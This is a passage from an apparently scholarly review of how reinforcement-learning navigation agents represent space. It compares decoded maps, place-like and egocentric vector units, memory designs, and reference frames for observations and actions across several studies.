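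It is also possible that the sighted agents keep a map that the decoder failed to extract. The researchers note that any such map is considerably harder to decode than the blind agents' map. They also suggest that the memory might hold something sparser, such as a graph of which places connect to which, with the camera supplying the details when the agent arrives. A decoder trained to draw floor plans could do badly on such a memory, even if the agent could use it to find new routes.

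A more direct test of the conjecture would vary how much an agent sees and keep everything else the same. The plus-maze experiment with Pedamonti and colleagues' recurrent agents did this on a small scale. Units had higher spatial information when the agent saw only 3 × 3 squares than when it saw the whole maze. Jin and Jia (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, also limited a recurrent agent to a 3 × 3 view, in new, procedurally generated mazes, so it had to gather evidence over time. They found a strong linear relationship between the agent's internal activity and the shape of its paths. This would be expected if a narrow view encourages spatial memory, but they would need a comparison with wider views to show that the narrow view was responsible.

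A narrow view is evidently not enough by itself to make an agent's position linearly decodable. Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained foraging agents that also had a narrow view, but a linear decoder could read an agent's position only if the agent had learned to predict it as well as to earn reward. For agents that had learned both, decoding improved over the course of training.

### Sighted agents in furnished rooms and on a robot

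In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) tried to decode only whether the agent could stand at a particular nearby point, such as two grid steps ahead, which is less demanding than decoding a whole floor plan. Their agents had a camera and a 512-unit GRU memory, and moved through simulated furnished rooms. Some had to find a type of object, such as a bowl. Others had to reach a target point, and received its distance and direction at every step.

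For the analysis, the researchers recorded a person exploring the rooms, with deliberate collisions and return visits, and led every network, trained or untrained, along the same 101 paths. This gave all the networks comparable inputs and included many mistakes, which good agents rarely make. It also meant the decoders read the agents' memories in situations the agents might never have reached on their own.

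For the better of the two object-seeking agents, a decoder could partly distinguish points the agent could reach from points it could not. For the point directly ahead, the decoder scored a randomly chosen reachable case above a randomly chosen unreachable one 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Decoders did worse on untrained networks and on the other agent, which had a weaker vision network and found its object in 12% of trials, compared with 46% for the better agent. Decoding was best for points ahead of the agent and got worse for points further towards its back. A decoder could also partly tell whether the agent had visited its present location before, but the agent's distance and direction from its starting point were no easier to decode than in the untrained networks. The better agent's representation looks more like a summary of the current view, with some record of places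 already visited, than a layout of the room.

When agents received the goal's distance and direction, decoders could predict which points were reachable all around the agent. Decoders could do the same with untrained networks, so the information did not depend on learning to navigate. To find its source, Dwivedi and colleagues disabled one input at a time. When they blanked the image, points behind the agent became the easiest to predict. Their explanation is that a change in the distance to the goal shows that the agent has just moved, and it must have come from somewhere it could stand. When they replaced the goal information with noise, points in view became the easiest to predict.

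In this vision-only test, training the agent to navigate did not make reachable points easier to decode when its vision network had already learned to classify photographs. Training did make the point directly ahead easier to decode when the agent used a small vision network that started from random weights. A researcher who looked only at the trained agents could easily have credited navigation training with information that the input and the pretrained vision network already supplied.

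Dwivedi and colleagues also removed units by fixing each one at its average activity. In an agent that received the goal's distance and direction, removing the 50 units most useful for predicting reachable points made almost no difference, but removing six units associated with the distance to the goal drastically reduced performance. In the object-seeking agent, removing the units for reachable points made its paths less efficient but raised its success rate, possibly because it explored more. The agents with goal information seem to have barely needed the obstacle information in those 50 units, although other units may have held the same information.

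Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, trained an agent in simulation and ran it on a real robot. The agent had a colour camera, a scanner that measures the distance to obstacles, and odometry, an estimate of its own movement. The researchers could decode a map of the 3 × 3 metres around the robot from the agent's GRU memory. The agent depended more on the scanner and odometry than on the colour images, and they found no evidence that it formed correct long-term plans. The scanner already measures much of the free space near the robot, so the agent needs little further processing to form a decodable local map. Decoding this map doesn't show whether the memory still holds information about a room after the robot has left it.

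### Sparse and dense features in the same maze

Lin and colleagues varied the format of the visual input and the type of memory separately. Their agents searched for an invisible reward in a 19 × 19 maze with walls on 15% of the tiles. The walls looked alike and stayed in place from trial to trial. Each trial started at a random location at least 5 units from the reward, and the agent had up to 900 actions to reach it.

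A vision network turns each first-person image into 256 numbers, and a layer of trained weights reduces these to 16 features. In the dense version, the features go to the agent's memory at every step. In the sparse version, the network sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds its running average by 2.43 standard deviations, so on average about 2.5% of the features are active at a time. The memory therefore receives no visual input on at least about 60% of steps, and on more if some features are active together.

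Lin and colleagues modelled this on the hippocampus. A region called the dentate gyrus, where only a small share of cells are active, sends its output to a region called CA3, where cells often fire in sequence. Their stand-in for CA3 is a shift register, a chain of units that passes activity along by one place per step. For a single feature,

x(t + 1) = S x(t) + J u(t)

Here x(t) lists the activity of every place in the chain at step t, and u(t) is the feature's value. S moves each value one place along and drops the last one. J copies the new input into the first R places. The chain has L + R − 1 places.

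With R = 3 and L = 4, the chain has six places. If the feature has the value 1 at one step and 0 afterwards, the activity moves along like this:

| Steps after the input | Activity of the six places |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 1 1 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 1 1 1 0 0 |
| 3 | 0 0 1 1 1 0 |
| 4 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 |
| 5 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 |
| 6 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 |

After that the chain is empty. While the input is in the chain, its location shows how long ago it arrived. If the feature is 1 again two steps after the first time, the new activity adds to the old, and the third row becomes 1 1 2 1 1 0.

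The main version of the agent uses R = 8 and L = 64. Each of the 16 features has its own chain of 71 places, so a brief glimpse of something remains in memory for 71 steps.

The researchers built in the chains, their length and the sparseness of the features. They also trained the vision network beforehand and then froze it. Learning from reward determined which 16 features the agent extracted from its view, and it trained the output layers, which turned the activity in the chains into actions and value estimates. The output layers also received ten depth readings directly, to help the agent steer round walls. For comparison, the researchers replaced the chains with an LSTM that had about as many trainable weights, and with several kinds of fixed memory, including a recurrent network with random weights and HiPPO, which summarises past input as a combination of standard curves.

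The table gives the share of trials in which each agent reached the reward.

| Memory | Sparse input | Dense input |
|---|---|---|
| Shift register, fixed | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Random recurrent network, fixed | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| HiPPO, three versions, fixed | 0.52 to 0.65 | 0.38 to 0.65 |

Only two combinations reached 80% success in every run within 350 million frames of training. The LSTM with dense input took 136 million frames on average, and the shift register with sparse input took 174 million.

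The better format depends on the agent's memory. Sparse input reduced the LSTM agent's performance by 37 percentage points, while dense input reduced the shift-register agent's by 15. Lin and colleagues think an LSTM can combine many weak signals to determine the agent's position, which makes retaining any one of them for long less important. With sparse input, the agent has to retain a rare signal for many steps, and the shift register does that without any learning. Adding noise to the images harmed the dense LSTM agent more than the sparse shift-register agent, as one would expect if the threshold filters out weak signals.

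Chain length also mattered. With L at 16 or 1 and R still at 8, the agent often reached the reward, but it was much less likely to do so 100 times in a row. With L and R both at 1, which leaves almost no memory, it never became reliable. The researchers caution that the effects may depend on the maze and on the training settings. The main version learned five other random mazes at a similar speed, but chain length mattered less when each action lasted for more frames.

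### Where the place fields come from

Unit activity differed greatly between the two most successful agents. In the shift-register agent with sparse input, many units in both the chains and the output layers were each active in one part of the maze. In the LSTM agent with dense input, the units' activity was spread out and did not resemble that of place cells.

These agents differed in memory as well as input format, so the sparse input may not be the only cause. Lin and colleagues compared success rates for all four combinations of memory and input, but spatial tuning for only two. Separating the two influences would require spatial activity maps for the other two combinations, an LSTM agent with sparse input and a shift-register agent with dense input.

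Some of the localised activity follows from the design. A sparse feature is active only in the few places where the view triggers it. From the ninth unit in a chain onwards, each unit repeats the previous unit's activity one step later. A unit about 40 positions along can therefore have a place field only if the agent tends to be in the same part of the maze about 40 steps after the feature was active, which depends on the routes it usually takes. During training, the agent's paths from different starting points began to converge, and many of them led through the bottom right corner. The place fields gradually stabilised over the same period.

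The chains show the limits of this mechanism. Units further along had broader fields, as expected if small differences between trips add up. Spatial information, measured in bits per step, was highest about 16 steps after the input and then declined. Differences in the scale of activity cannot explain this decline, because the units from the ninth onwards all carry the same signal.

Training made the activity maps of the 16 features progressively less correlated, so that together the features distinguished more places. The input features of the dense LSTM agent did not change in this way.

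The researchers then moved the reward from near the bottom right corner to the lower left and continued training. The place fields shifted, as they do in the hippocampus when a goal moves. Neuroscientists call this remapping. A new goal leads to new routes, and a chain unit's field will move with the route even if the same view triggers the feature, so the shift in this agent need not mean that the units encode the reward. The features' own fields were more stable, which fits this explanation.

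The agent needed about 50 million frames to learn the new location, compared with about 350 million to learn the original task. The population's activity also changed less after the move than it had during the original training. Some of what the agent had learned about the maze evidently carried over.

The dense LSTM agent's paths converged less before they reached the reward. Lin and colleagues suggest that the agent relied more on visual search, because the dense features made it easier to get information about the goal from the current view. If so, this is an example of the simpler solution that Wijmans and colleagues had in mind, and it works well, since this agent had the highest success rate.

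### Coordinates and grid codes

Some agents receive their position as an input, and the format matters there too. Walczak, Aalishah and colleagues (2025), in *EDEN*, trained agents to reach a fixed goal, either in an open room or in a space where a wall stood in the way. Each agent received one of four inputs:

| Input | Numbers per step |
|---|---|
| Camera image | 27,648 |
| Horizontal position of the goal in the image, from an object detector | 2 |
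| The agent's coordinates and heading | 4 |
| A grid code for the agent's position, and its heading | 74 |

All the agents also received their forward and turning speeds. The grid code consists of 72 numbers modeled on grid cells. To compute each one, the researchers add three waves that cross the floor in different directions and set negative sums to zero, which leaves a regular pattern of peaks. The 72 patterns differ in scale, offset and orientation. A fixed formula computes the grid code from the coordinates, so it contains no additional information about position.

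The researchers first used MiniWorld, a simple simulator. In the open room, agents learned quickly and stably with every format except the raw image. With the wall in place, the agents that received coordinates never reached the goal in 1,000 test trials, although their rewards suggest they avoided obstacles well. The agents with the grid code succeeded more than 94% of the time and did better than those with camera images. The agents with the object detector only turned on the spot, probably because the detector provides nothing useful while the wall hides the goal, and because the agents in this simulator had no recurrent memory.

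Coordinates always reveal where the agent is, so the failure with coordinates needs a different explanation. A likely one is that, near a wall, the best action can change abruptly between neighbouring positions, and a network that receives smoothly varying coordinates has to learn where those changes occur. The numbers in the grid code rise and fall at many places across the floor, so a network can more easily combine them into different actions for different areas.

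Other agents, trained differently, can navigate well using coordinates. Wijmans and colleagues gave blind agents fixed coordinates in a single familiar house, and the agents' paths were 99% efficient. Those agents had an LSTM, whereas Walczak and colleagues' agents in MiniWorld had no memory and only limited training. The EDEN result is therefore better evidence of how quickly a particular network learns from coordinates than of what an agent can learn from them.

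In Gazebo, a more realistic simulator, agents learned fastest and most stably with the object detector, and those with the grid code reached a similar success rate after a million steps. The Gazebo agents also had an LSTM and 36 readings of the distance to obstacles, so the detector's better results there than in MiniWorld cannot be attributed to the detector itself.

These are all effects on performance. The researchers computed the grid code from the agent's true position and supplied it as an input while training the policy. They later trained a separate LSTM to predict the code from images and movement, using the correct values as targets, so its grid-like activity was also taught directly. They did not examine the units inside the policy network. The agents with coordinates may have developed place-like units despite failing behind the wall, and the agents with the grid code may have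 succeeded without any.

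## Egocentric and allocentric observations

The coordinates and grid codes in Walczak and colleagues' study were fixed to the room, so a given input always corresponded to the same place. A camera image changes whenever the agent turns, and two different places can produce the same image. An agent that sees from its own viewpoint therefore has to work out which views come from the same place.

### Joining views and separating places

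Suppose the agent in the small maze sees only the cells straight ahead of it and the wall at the end. At (2,1), facing east, it sees three open cells and a white wall. When it turns north, it sees four open cells and a red wall, although its position has not changed. If it then walks to (4,1) and faces west, it again sees three open cells and a white wall. To keep track of its position, the agent has to recognize that the two different views from (2,1) come from the same place, and that the identical views from (2,1) and (4,1) come from different places.

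A top-down picture with north always at the top shows the agent in the same cell whichever way it faces, and in a different cell at each location. The agent still has to compare its position with the goal's.

Between these two lies a view that moves with the agent but doesn't turn. *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022), a study of simulated crowds, calls this a relative observation, as distinct from an absolute (allocentric) or an egocentric one. For an agent at (x, y) with heading θ and an object at (X, Y), reversing the earlier conversion gives the egocentric version:

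ahead = (X − x) cos θ + (Y − y) sin θ, left = −(X − x) sin θ + (Y − y) cos θ

If the agent is at (2,1) and faces north, a goal at the absolute position (5,2) is 3 east and 1 north in relative terms, and 1 ahead and 3 to the right in egocentric terms. Researchers often call any view centred on the agent "egocentric", even if the view does not turn with the agent.

Raju, Guntupalli and colleagues (2022), in *Space is a latent sequence*, studied how much of a room's layout can be recovered from each kind of input. Their model, the clone-structured causal graph, is not trained by reward. It learns to predict sequences of observations and actions, using hidden states that stand for the situations the learner might be in. Each hidden state produces exactly one observation, but several hidden states, called clones, can produce the same one. The model gives a sequence of observations and actions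 the probability

P = Σ P(z₁) Π P(zₙ₊₁, aₙ | zₙ)

Here zₙ is the hidden state and aₙ the action at step n. The product runs over the steps, and the sum over every sequence of clones that would produce the observations. The learning algorithm alternates between estimating which clones were active and adjusting the transition probabilities to fit those estimates.

The number of clones an observation needs depends on the sequences it appears in. If D appears in the sequences A–D–E, B–D–E and C–D–F, one clone of D can serve the first two, because E follows D in both. The third needs a separate clone, because otherwise the model could not predict F.

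Raju and colleagues applied this model to a room of 7 × 7 locations in two versions, each with 50,000 steps of experience.

| | Allocentric version | Egocentric version |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Left, right, up, down | Forward, turn left, turn right |
| Observation | Label of the current location | Window of 4 × 3 cells around the learner |
| Distinct observations | 9 | 117 |
| Hidden states used per location | 1 | 4, one per heading |
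| Layout recovered | 7 × 7 grid | 7 × 7 grid |

Neither input identifies the location directly. In the allocentric version, 49 locations share nine labels, so each label fits five or six locations on average. In the egocentric version, 196 combinations of location and heading share 117 observations. The egocentric learner has four times as many states to tell apart, but each observation fits fewer of them on average.

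The model joins the four views of a location by learning that a turn leads from one to the next, but it does not merge them into a single state. Each clone depends on heading as well as position, so none is a place-like unit. A network can represent a room's connectivity correctly without such units.

Places are harder to tell apart when they look alike for many steps. In two identical rooms joined by a corridor, the same clones were active at matching locations. Rotating one room by 180 degrees did not change this, whereas in rats the repetition disappears when the rooms face different ways. With an added compass signal, the model distinguished the rotated rooms. The model also learned the layout of uniform rooms less well as they grew from 7 to 11 locations wide, because the middle of a large empty room looks the same for long stretches.

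These results show that a sequence of egocentric views and actions can contain enough information to recover a layout. However, the model was designed to look for hidden states of this kind, and an agent trained by reward will not necessarily do so.

### A code organised by goal and view

In *Lessons from reinforcement learning for biological representations of space*, Muryy, Siddharth and colleagues (2019) analysed a network that Zhu and colleagues had published in 2017. It learned from reward to navigate to the view shown in a target image. The network receives the target image and the current camera image. It processes both with the same layers, which build on a pretrained vision network, and combines them into 512 numbers. Further layers turn these numbers into actions and a value estimate. The agent moves in half-metre steps and turns by 90 degrees.

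With four headings and five targets, the network produces 20 different patterns of activity at each location. If it organised its activity by position, those 20 patterns would be close together, and patterns from distant locations would be far apart. Muryy and colleagues tested this by comparing the distance between patterns with the physical distance between the locations. The correlation over all pairs was only 0.09 in a simulated bathroom, and between 0.14 and 0.24 in a bedroom, a kitchen and a living room.

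Among pairs with the same target and heading, the correlation in the bathroom rose to 0.67. Only about one pair in twenty meets this condition, so differences in target and heading obscure the effect of position in the full comparison. A two-dimensional plot of the patterns showed the same ordering. The patterns clustered by target, except that two targets with very similar images shared a cluster. Within that shared cluster, the patterns separated into strips by heading, and along each strip they changed gradually with location.

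The network's activity thus encodes position, which a trained nonlinear decoder can read. The network has a "map" in the weakest sense, but its activity mainly reflects what the agent sees and where it has to go.

Muryy and colleagues also tested whether the trained network's code supports simple geometry. They averaged the patterns for two locations and decoded a position from the result, which should lie halfway between the two. For comparison, they built a code by hand from the angles between visible points, favouring distant points because their angles change little as the observer moves. Errors in the hand-built code grew steadily with the distance between the two locations, as expected of a geometric representation, but errors in the trained network's code did not. When they averaged patterns from different headings, the decoded headings had no systematic bias but were widely spread.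 They caution that the inputs to the two codes differ too much to compare the sizes of their errors.

The clustering by target and heading is unsurprising, because the two images are the network's inputs. Without an untrained network for comparison, we cannot tell how much of the order within each cluster comes from navigation training, because photographs taken half a metre apart with the same heading already look alike. The analysis does show that an agent can learn to reach its targets without grouping the different views of a place together in its activity.

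### Fixed and resetting coordinates

An agent given fixed coordinates does not have to combine its separate views, but what it learns may apply only to one building. Wijmans and colleagues showed this by changing the coordinates given to their blind agents. In the main experiment, coordinates are measured from the agent's starting point, so the same corner of a house has different coordinates in every trial. A blind agent has no other way to recognise the corner, so even a house it has visited many times is effectively unfamiliar.

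In the other experiment, they trained each agent in one of three buildings, with the same network and training method as before. Each agent received the goal's position and its own as coordinates with a fixed origin. These agents took the shortest paths instead of following walls, and they always reached the goal in their own building but never in a new one.

When an agent receives fixed coordinates in one building, its inputs determine its true state. The best action for a given position, heading and goal is always the same, so training can store the routes in the network's weights. An agent whose coordinates reset has to find the walls again in every trial and keep what it finds in memory. Decoding a layout from activity would therefore test different things in the two agents, since the agent with fixed coordinates may store its building's layout in its weights.

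Wijmans and colleagues changed the number of buildings and the coordinate system at the same time, so the experiment does not show how much each change contributed. An agent trained in one building might fail elsewhere even if its coordinates were reset. An agent trained in many buildings with fixed coordinates would face a different problem, because the same coordinates could refer to open floor in one building and a wall in another.

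The important difference between the two experiments is whether an observation identifies a permanent place or only a place relative to where the trial began. The contrast is not between egocentric and allocentric observations, because the coordinates in both experiments do not change when the agent turns during a trial.

### Agent-centred views in new situations

An agent-centred view can help an agent apply what it has learned in one place to another. In an example from *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes* (2020), an agent at (2,1) learns not to move left into a wall. If its input is a fixed grid, the weights that change are tied to the cell it occupies, which does little to stop it from walking into a similar wall at (4,1). If the grid is always centred on the agent, the wall appears in the same part of the input both times. Centring the grid raised the share of tasks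 that the agents completed from 32% to 84% in one comparison and from 10% to 24% in another. The centred input was large enough to show the whole original grid, so the improvement did not come from showing the agents less of it.

*Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) tested a kind of generalisation that has little to do with location. Agents followed instructions to find objects or to put them on a bed. During training, three objects appeared in both kinds of instruction and seven only in instructions to find. The agents then had to put those seven on the bed.

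One group of agents saw a whole 9 × 9 room from above, and another saw only a 5 × 5 area centred on the agent. The centred view lowered training accuracy from 99% to 93% but raised accuracy on the new instructions from 40% to 60%. Agents that saw a three-dimensional room from their own viewpoint reached 63% on the new instructions. The improvement is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain because each group had only five agents and the standard deviation was 14 points.

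The smaller view also hid part of the room, but Hill and colleagues found in control experiments that this alone did not produce the same improvement. They think the agent benefits from always appearing at the same place in the image, which makes perception easier.

*Combining imitation and deep reinforcement learning to accomplish human-level performance* (2022) provides weaker evidence. Its agents searched for rewards in a virtual landscape, and those that received egocentric data as well as their allocentric position did better than those that received only their position. This was true for all 50 agents that learned by imitation followed by reinforcement learning, and for 37 of 50 that learned by imitation alone. But the agents with only their position had less information, so the comparison does not show that an allocentric format is worse.

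An egocentric view that helps agents does not necessarily help people. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) gave each agent an image centred on its own character because such views help agents generalise. It gave human players a fixed view of the room because players in pilot tests found the moving image confusing.

### Absolute and relative object coordinates

*Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml et al., 2026) changed the coordinates while keeping the network and training method the same. Its agents receive a list of objects with their types, positions and velocities instead of an image. The absolute version measures positions from a corner of the screen, while the relative version measures them from one chosen object, the anchor, which is usually the character the agent controls.

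Across 13 Atari games, relative coordinates raised a transformer's score from 0.54 to 1.10, where 0 is random play and 1 is human level. A transformer is a network that compares the objects with one another. A simpler feedforward network improved from 0.62 to 0.77, and an agent that received images scored 0.69. Each score is an average of the middle half of the results, which limits the influence of outliers.

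The improvement was uneven across games. In *Asterix*, where the same arrangement of objects occurs on many platforms, the transformer's average score rose from about 11,000 to about 214,000. In *Pong* it fell from 18 to 13, possibly because the absolute position of the paddle matters there. It also fell in *Kangaroo*, but the higher average for absolute coordinates came from a single training run.

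The researchers then shifted everything on the screen by the same amount, without further training. The transformer with absolute coordinates lost 50% of its performance, and the one with relative coordinates lost about 1%. This difference was inevitable, because subtracting one position from another cancels the shift and leaves the relative inputs unchanged. A more informative test altered the games themselves, for example by moving platforms or hiding an opponent, and the losses were 30% with absolute coordinates and 4% with relative ones. The agent that received images lost only 7%, so relative coordinates are not the only way to cope with such changes.

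In these games the researchers shifted the coordinates but did not rotate them. They included rotation in a game of tag, in which the agent steers a moving character towards a target while five distracting objects move around. The transformer made 22.4 catches in 500 steps when the coordinates moved and turned with its character, compared with 1.8 when the coordinates were absolute. The researchers did not test coordinates that moved without turning, so the effect of rotation alone is unknown.

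They did vary the anchor:

| Coordinates measured from | Catches in 500 steps |
|---|---|
| The agent's own character | 22.4 |
| The target | 20.7 |
| A stationary landmark | 1.4 |
| A moving distraction | 0.7 |
| A fixed corner (absolute) | 1.8 |

Coordinates measured from the landmark also stay the same when the whole scene shifts, but they did not help the agent learn. Within the game, a stationary landmark is another fixed origin. The benefit seems to come from measuring from an object that matters to the next action, so that situations requiring the same response produce similar inputs. Measuring from the target worked almost as well as measuring from the agent's own character, so the coordinates do not have to be egocentric.

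Derstroff and colleagues chose the anchors by hand and assumed the exact positions of all objects were known. They measured only performance, so their results do not show whether the two kinds of input lead to different internal representations.

### Combining a view with a set of actions

In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020) found that a view that makes a judgement easy does not necessarily make it easy to act on. Their task was based on experiments with chimpanzees. The agent controls a low-ranking animal, which earns 1,000 points for taking a piece of food that a dominant animal is not looking at and loses 1,000 if the dominant animal is looking at it. The dominant animal stays in place.

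To remove navigation from the task, the researchers first trained a network on labeled opening scenes to judge whether the dominant animal could see the food. With an allocentric view, the network exceeded 90% accuracy after four passes through the training data and later came close to 100%. With an egocentric view, it reached about 83% after 20 passes.

The design of the scenes may explain part of this difference. The dominant animal and the food always start within the same 5 × 5 area. With 25 × 24 pairs of positions and four headings for the dominant animal, there are 2,400 possible arrangements. In the allocentric version, each arrangement looks the same wherever the agent starts, apart from the agent's own mark. If the researchers divided the scenes at random, nearly every arrangement in the test data also occurred in the training data, and the network could have memorised the answers.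 In the egocentric version, where an arrangement appears in the view depends on the agent's starting row. The agent always starts facing east, so this test never involved a rotated view.

Labash and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train agents on the full task, with each combination of view and actions. Allocentric actions were steps north, south, east or west, and egocentric ones were steps forward, backward, left or right. After every step, the agent faced the way it had moved. All the agents had an LSTM and trained for 20 million steps.

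Only the agents with an egocentric view and egocentric actions learned the task quickly and well. They took the food in 93% of the trials in which they should have, and left it alone in 99% of those in which they should not. With an allocentric view and allocentric actions, the figures were 78% and 96%, and agents with an allocentric view and egocentric actions did about as well. The remaining combination, an egocentric view with allocentric actions, appears to have been much worse, taking the food in only 33% of the trials in which it should have. (The paper's text assigns this figure to agents with an allocentric view and allocentric actions, but it has already given 78% for them.)

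An agent with an egocentric view and egocentric actions can step forward when the food is ahead. With allocentric actions, it also needs to know its heading, which its view does not show. It could in principle keep track of its heading, since it always starts facing east and has a memory, but the agents evidently did not learn to do this well.

Agents with an allocentric view do receive their own heading. With allocentric actions they don't need it to approach the food, so their slower learning probably has another cause. They have to compare two positions on a grid, and food three cells to the east corresponds to a different pair of positions depending on where the agent stands. Absolute coordinates created the same obstacle in the Atari games. The relative coordinates in those games kept the axes of the screen, which are also the axes of the joystick, while those in the game of tag turned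 with the character the agent steered. In both cases, the most successful observations used the same axes as the actions. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng found that the action frame also affects which spatial units form.

In three of the four kinds of agent, a linear decoder could reliably read from the agent's activity what the dominant animal could see. At least two of the less successful kinds therefore encoded this information, and their poor results seem to have come from difficulty turning it into the right movements.

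## How the task and the available actions jointly decide which units appear

Labash and colleagues measured their agents' performance but did not classify the units inside them, so their experiment does not show whether changing the action frame also changes the units. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng tested this by varying the task and the set of actions and examining which units formed. All their agents had a first-person view of the room.

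Research on animals only loosely supports the intuitive guess that agents develop units in the same reference frame as their actions, whether allocentric or egocentric. The hippocampus, which many neuroscientists regard as the site of an allocentric map, also contains egocentric cells. Neuroscientists have also recorded many place cells while an animal foraged at random or ran along a well-practised track, which makes it hard to link the cells to any particular way of navigating.

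### Guidance and aiming

In guidance, the agent has to find a fixed, unmarked place from the landmarks around it. *A map of spatial navigation for neuroscience* (Parra-Barrero, Vijayabaskaran and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rodent whose burrow lies midway between three prominent trees. No single tree marks the burrow, so the animal has to use its distances from several trees, or the angles between them. In aiming, the agent moves towards a visible cue at the goal. The paper also notes that "guidance" has changed meaning since 1978, when O'Keefe and Nadel used it for approaching a single landmark or keeping a fixed distance from it, which is closer to aiming.

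Vijayabaskaran and Cheng set both tasks in the same simulated room, 2.75 metres square, with a different colour on each wall. In the guidance task, the goal stayed in one place throughout training. In the aiming task, a red cylinder marked the goal, and the goal and cylinder moved together to a new random place every 10 trials. Each agent trained for 4,000 trials, so an agent in the aiming task had to find the goal in about 400 places. The agent started each trial at a random position, and the trial ended when it reached the goal or had taken 100 steps. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step, which favoured short routes.

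### The network and its two sets of actions

At each step the agent received a 48 × 12 pixel colour image covering 240 degrees. In the feedforward network, three convolutional layers scanned the image for local patterns and fed a layer of 50 units, which fed one Q-value output for each available action. Because the 50 units that the researchers sorted come just before the outputs, their activity has to contain the information the network needs to calculate the right Q-values.

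The agent moved on a hexagonal grid, in which every point has six neighbours. The 12 allocentric actions were moving to the neighbour in any of six compass directions and turning on the spot to face any of those directions. The three egocentric actions were moving forward, turning 60 degrees left and turning 60 degrees right. An agent with egocentric actions needs three turns and a step forward to reach the point directly behind it, while one with allocentric actions needs a single move.

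In one experiment, the agent could use both egocentric and allocentric actions. There were only three egocentric actions and 12 allocentric ones, so a random choice would be egocentric only a fifth of the time. The researchers therefore gave the network four copies of each egocentric action, making 12 of each kind. During training, only the copy that the agent had chosen received credit for the outcome.

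### Free choice between the two sets

With both sets available, the agent came to choose mainly allocentric actions in guidance and mainly egocentric actions in aiming.

The copies could have influenced this choice, because the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, and four imperfect estimates of the same action give it four chances to be the highest. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng found no discernible difference in how an egocentric agent learned with one copy or four, but that comparison does not show whether the copies affect an agent's choice between the two sets of actions. The allocentric actions also had an advantage because they allow shorter routes. Neither factor can explain why the preference reversed, since both were the same in the two tasks.

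The shorter routes may partly explain the preference for allocentric actions in guidance. In aiming, however, the agent preferred egocentric actions even though they often take more steps. A likely reason is that it learned accurate values for them sooner. Agents allowed only one set of actions learned aiming much more quickly with the egocentric set.

The units differed between the tasks too. Place-like units formed in guidance and egocentric vector units in aiming, and both tasks produced units that varied with heading or responded only to particular views. The place fields covered the whole room but clustered around the goal, as they do in rats. Their entropy, which measures how evenly they covered the room, was 9.035 bits, compared with 9.288 for perfectly even coverage of the map's 625 squares. Fields spread evenly over about 84% of the floor would have the same entropy, so the clustering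 was fairly mild.

The free-choice experiment cannot show whether the task or the actions produced the difference in units, because the agent's actions changed with the task.

### The four combinations

Vijayabaskaran and Cheng therefore trained agents on each task with only one set of actions. The table shows which units formed.

| | Allocentric actions | Egocentric actions |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Place-like units | No place-like units; egocentric vector units did not persist |
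| Aiming | Few place-like units; far fewer egocentric vector units than with egocentric actions | Mostly egocentric vector units |

Which units form depends on both the task and the available actions. Agents with allocentric actions developed place-like units in guidance but few in aiming, so the actions alone do not determine the units. The task alone does not either, because agents with egocentric actions developed no place-like units in guidance.

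All four combinations also produced many units that varied with heading or responded only to particular views. The paper counts these units as egocentric when it concludes that egocentric representations arise in every combination, while allocentric ones arise only in guidance with allocentric actions. But a unit that responds in one part of the room, more strongly at some headings than others, could equally count as partly allocentric, so the claim that egocentric coding is more widespread depends on how one labels mixed units.

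The agents learned guidance at about the same speed with either set of actions, and ended up performing slightly better with the allocentric set. This may be only because egocentric agents spent steps turning, and each of those steps reduced their reward. Place-like units also took longer to form than egocentric ones. The researchers think this is because the network has to associate several different views with the same place, which takes more trials than learning a response to each view.

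### When the network can ignore heading

Vijayabaskaran and Cheng suggest that place-like units form in guidance because, just before the outputs, they are a simple way to produce the Q-values of the best policy. They argue that these values depend on the action and the agent's position but not on its heading. This argument holds only for allocentric actions, although they don't mention the action frame. The small maze from earlier illustrates this and offers a possible explanation for the other three combinations, but the researchers did not test this reasoning.

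Suppose the agent is at (2,2) and the goal is fixed at (5,2), three cells to the east. The reward is 1 at the goal, the discount factor is 0.9, and an egocentric agent needs one step to turn 90 degrees. If the agent acts as well as possible after its first action, the Q-values are:

| Heading | East | North | West | South | Forward | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
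| North | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| West | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| South | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

For example, if an agent facing north steps forward, it reaches (2,3), where the inner wall blocks the way east. It then has to turn round, return to the square it left, turn left and move forward three times. It reaches the goal on the eighth step, so the value is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48.

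The allocentric values are the same in every row, while the egocentric values change with heading. A place-like unit centred on (2,2) has the same activity for all four headings. With allocentric actions, it could contribute 0.81 to the output for east and 0.66 to each of the others, which would be right whichever way the agent faced. With egocentric actions, the best it could do alone is give each output its average over the four headings, about 0.59 for moving forward and 0.66 for either turn, so an agent that relied only on this unit would turn on the spot forever.

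A network that pools all the headings at a place loses information it needs if its actions are egocentric. If they are allocentric, it can safely pool the headings, which also saves units. Fifty place-like units could cover 50 parts of a room, but 50 units that each responded to only one of six headings could cover only about eight. Saving units would matter less in a wider layer, so a smaller share of its units might be place-like.

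However, the network does not have to pool headings, because it could use a separate unit for each heading and give all of these units the same connections to the outputs. In the guidance task with allocentric actions, some units varied with heading, which suggests that the network had pooled only some of the views.

In the aiming task, the agent's position does not determine the best action, because the goal moves. When actions are egocentric, the cue's position relative to the agent is enough to choose the best one. If the cue is three cells ahead with nothing in between, the agent should step forward, wherever it is in the room. An egocentric vector unit can drive this action anywhere in the room, because it responds to the cue's position relative to the agent.

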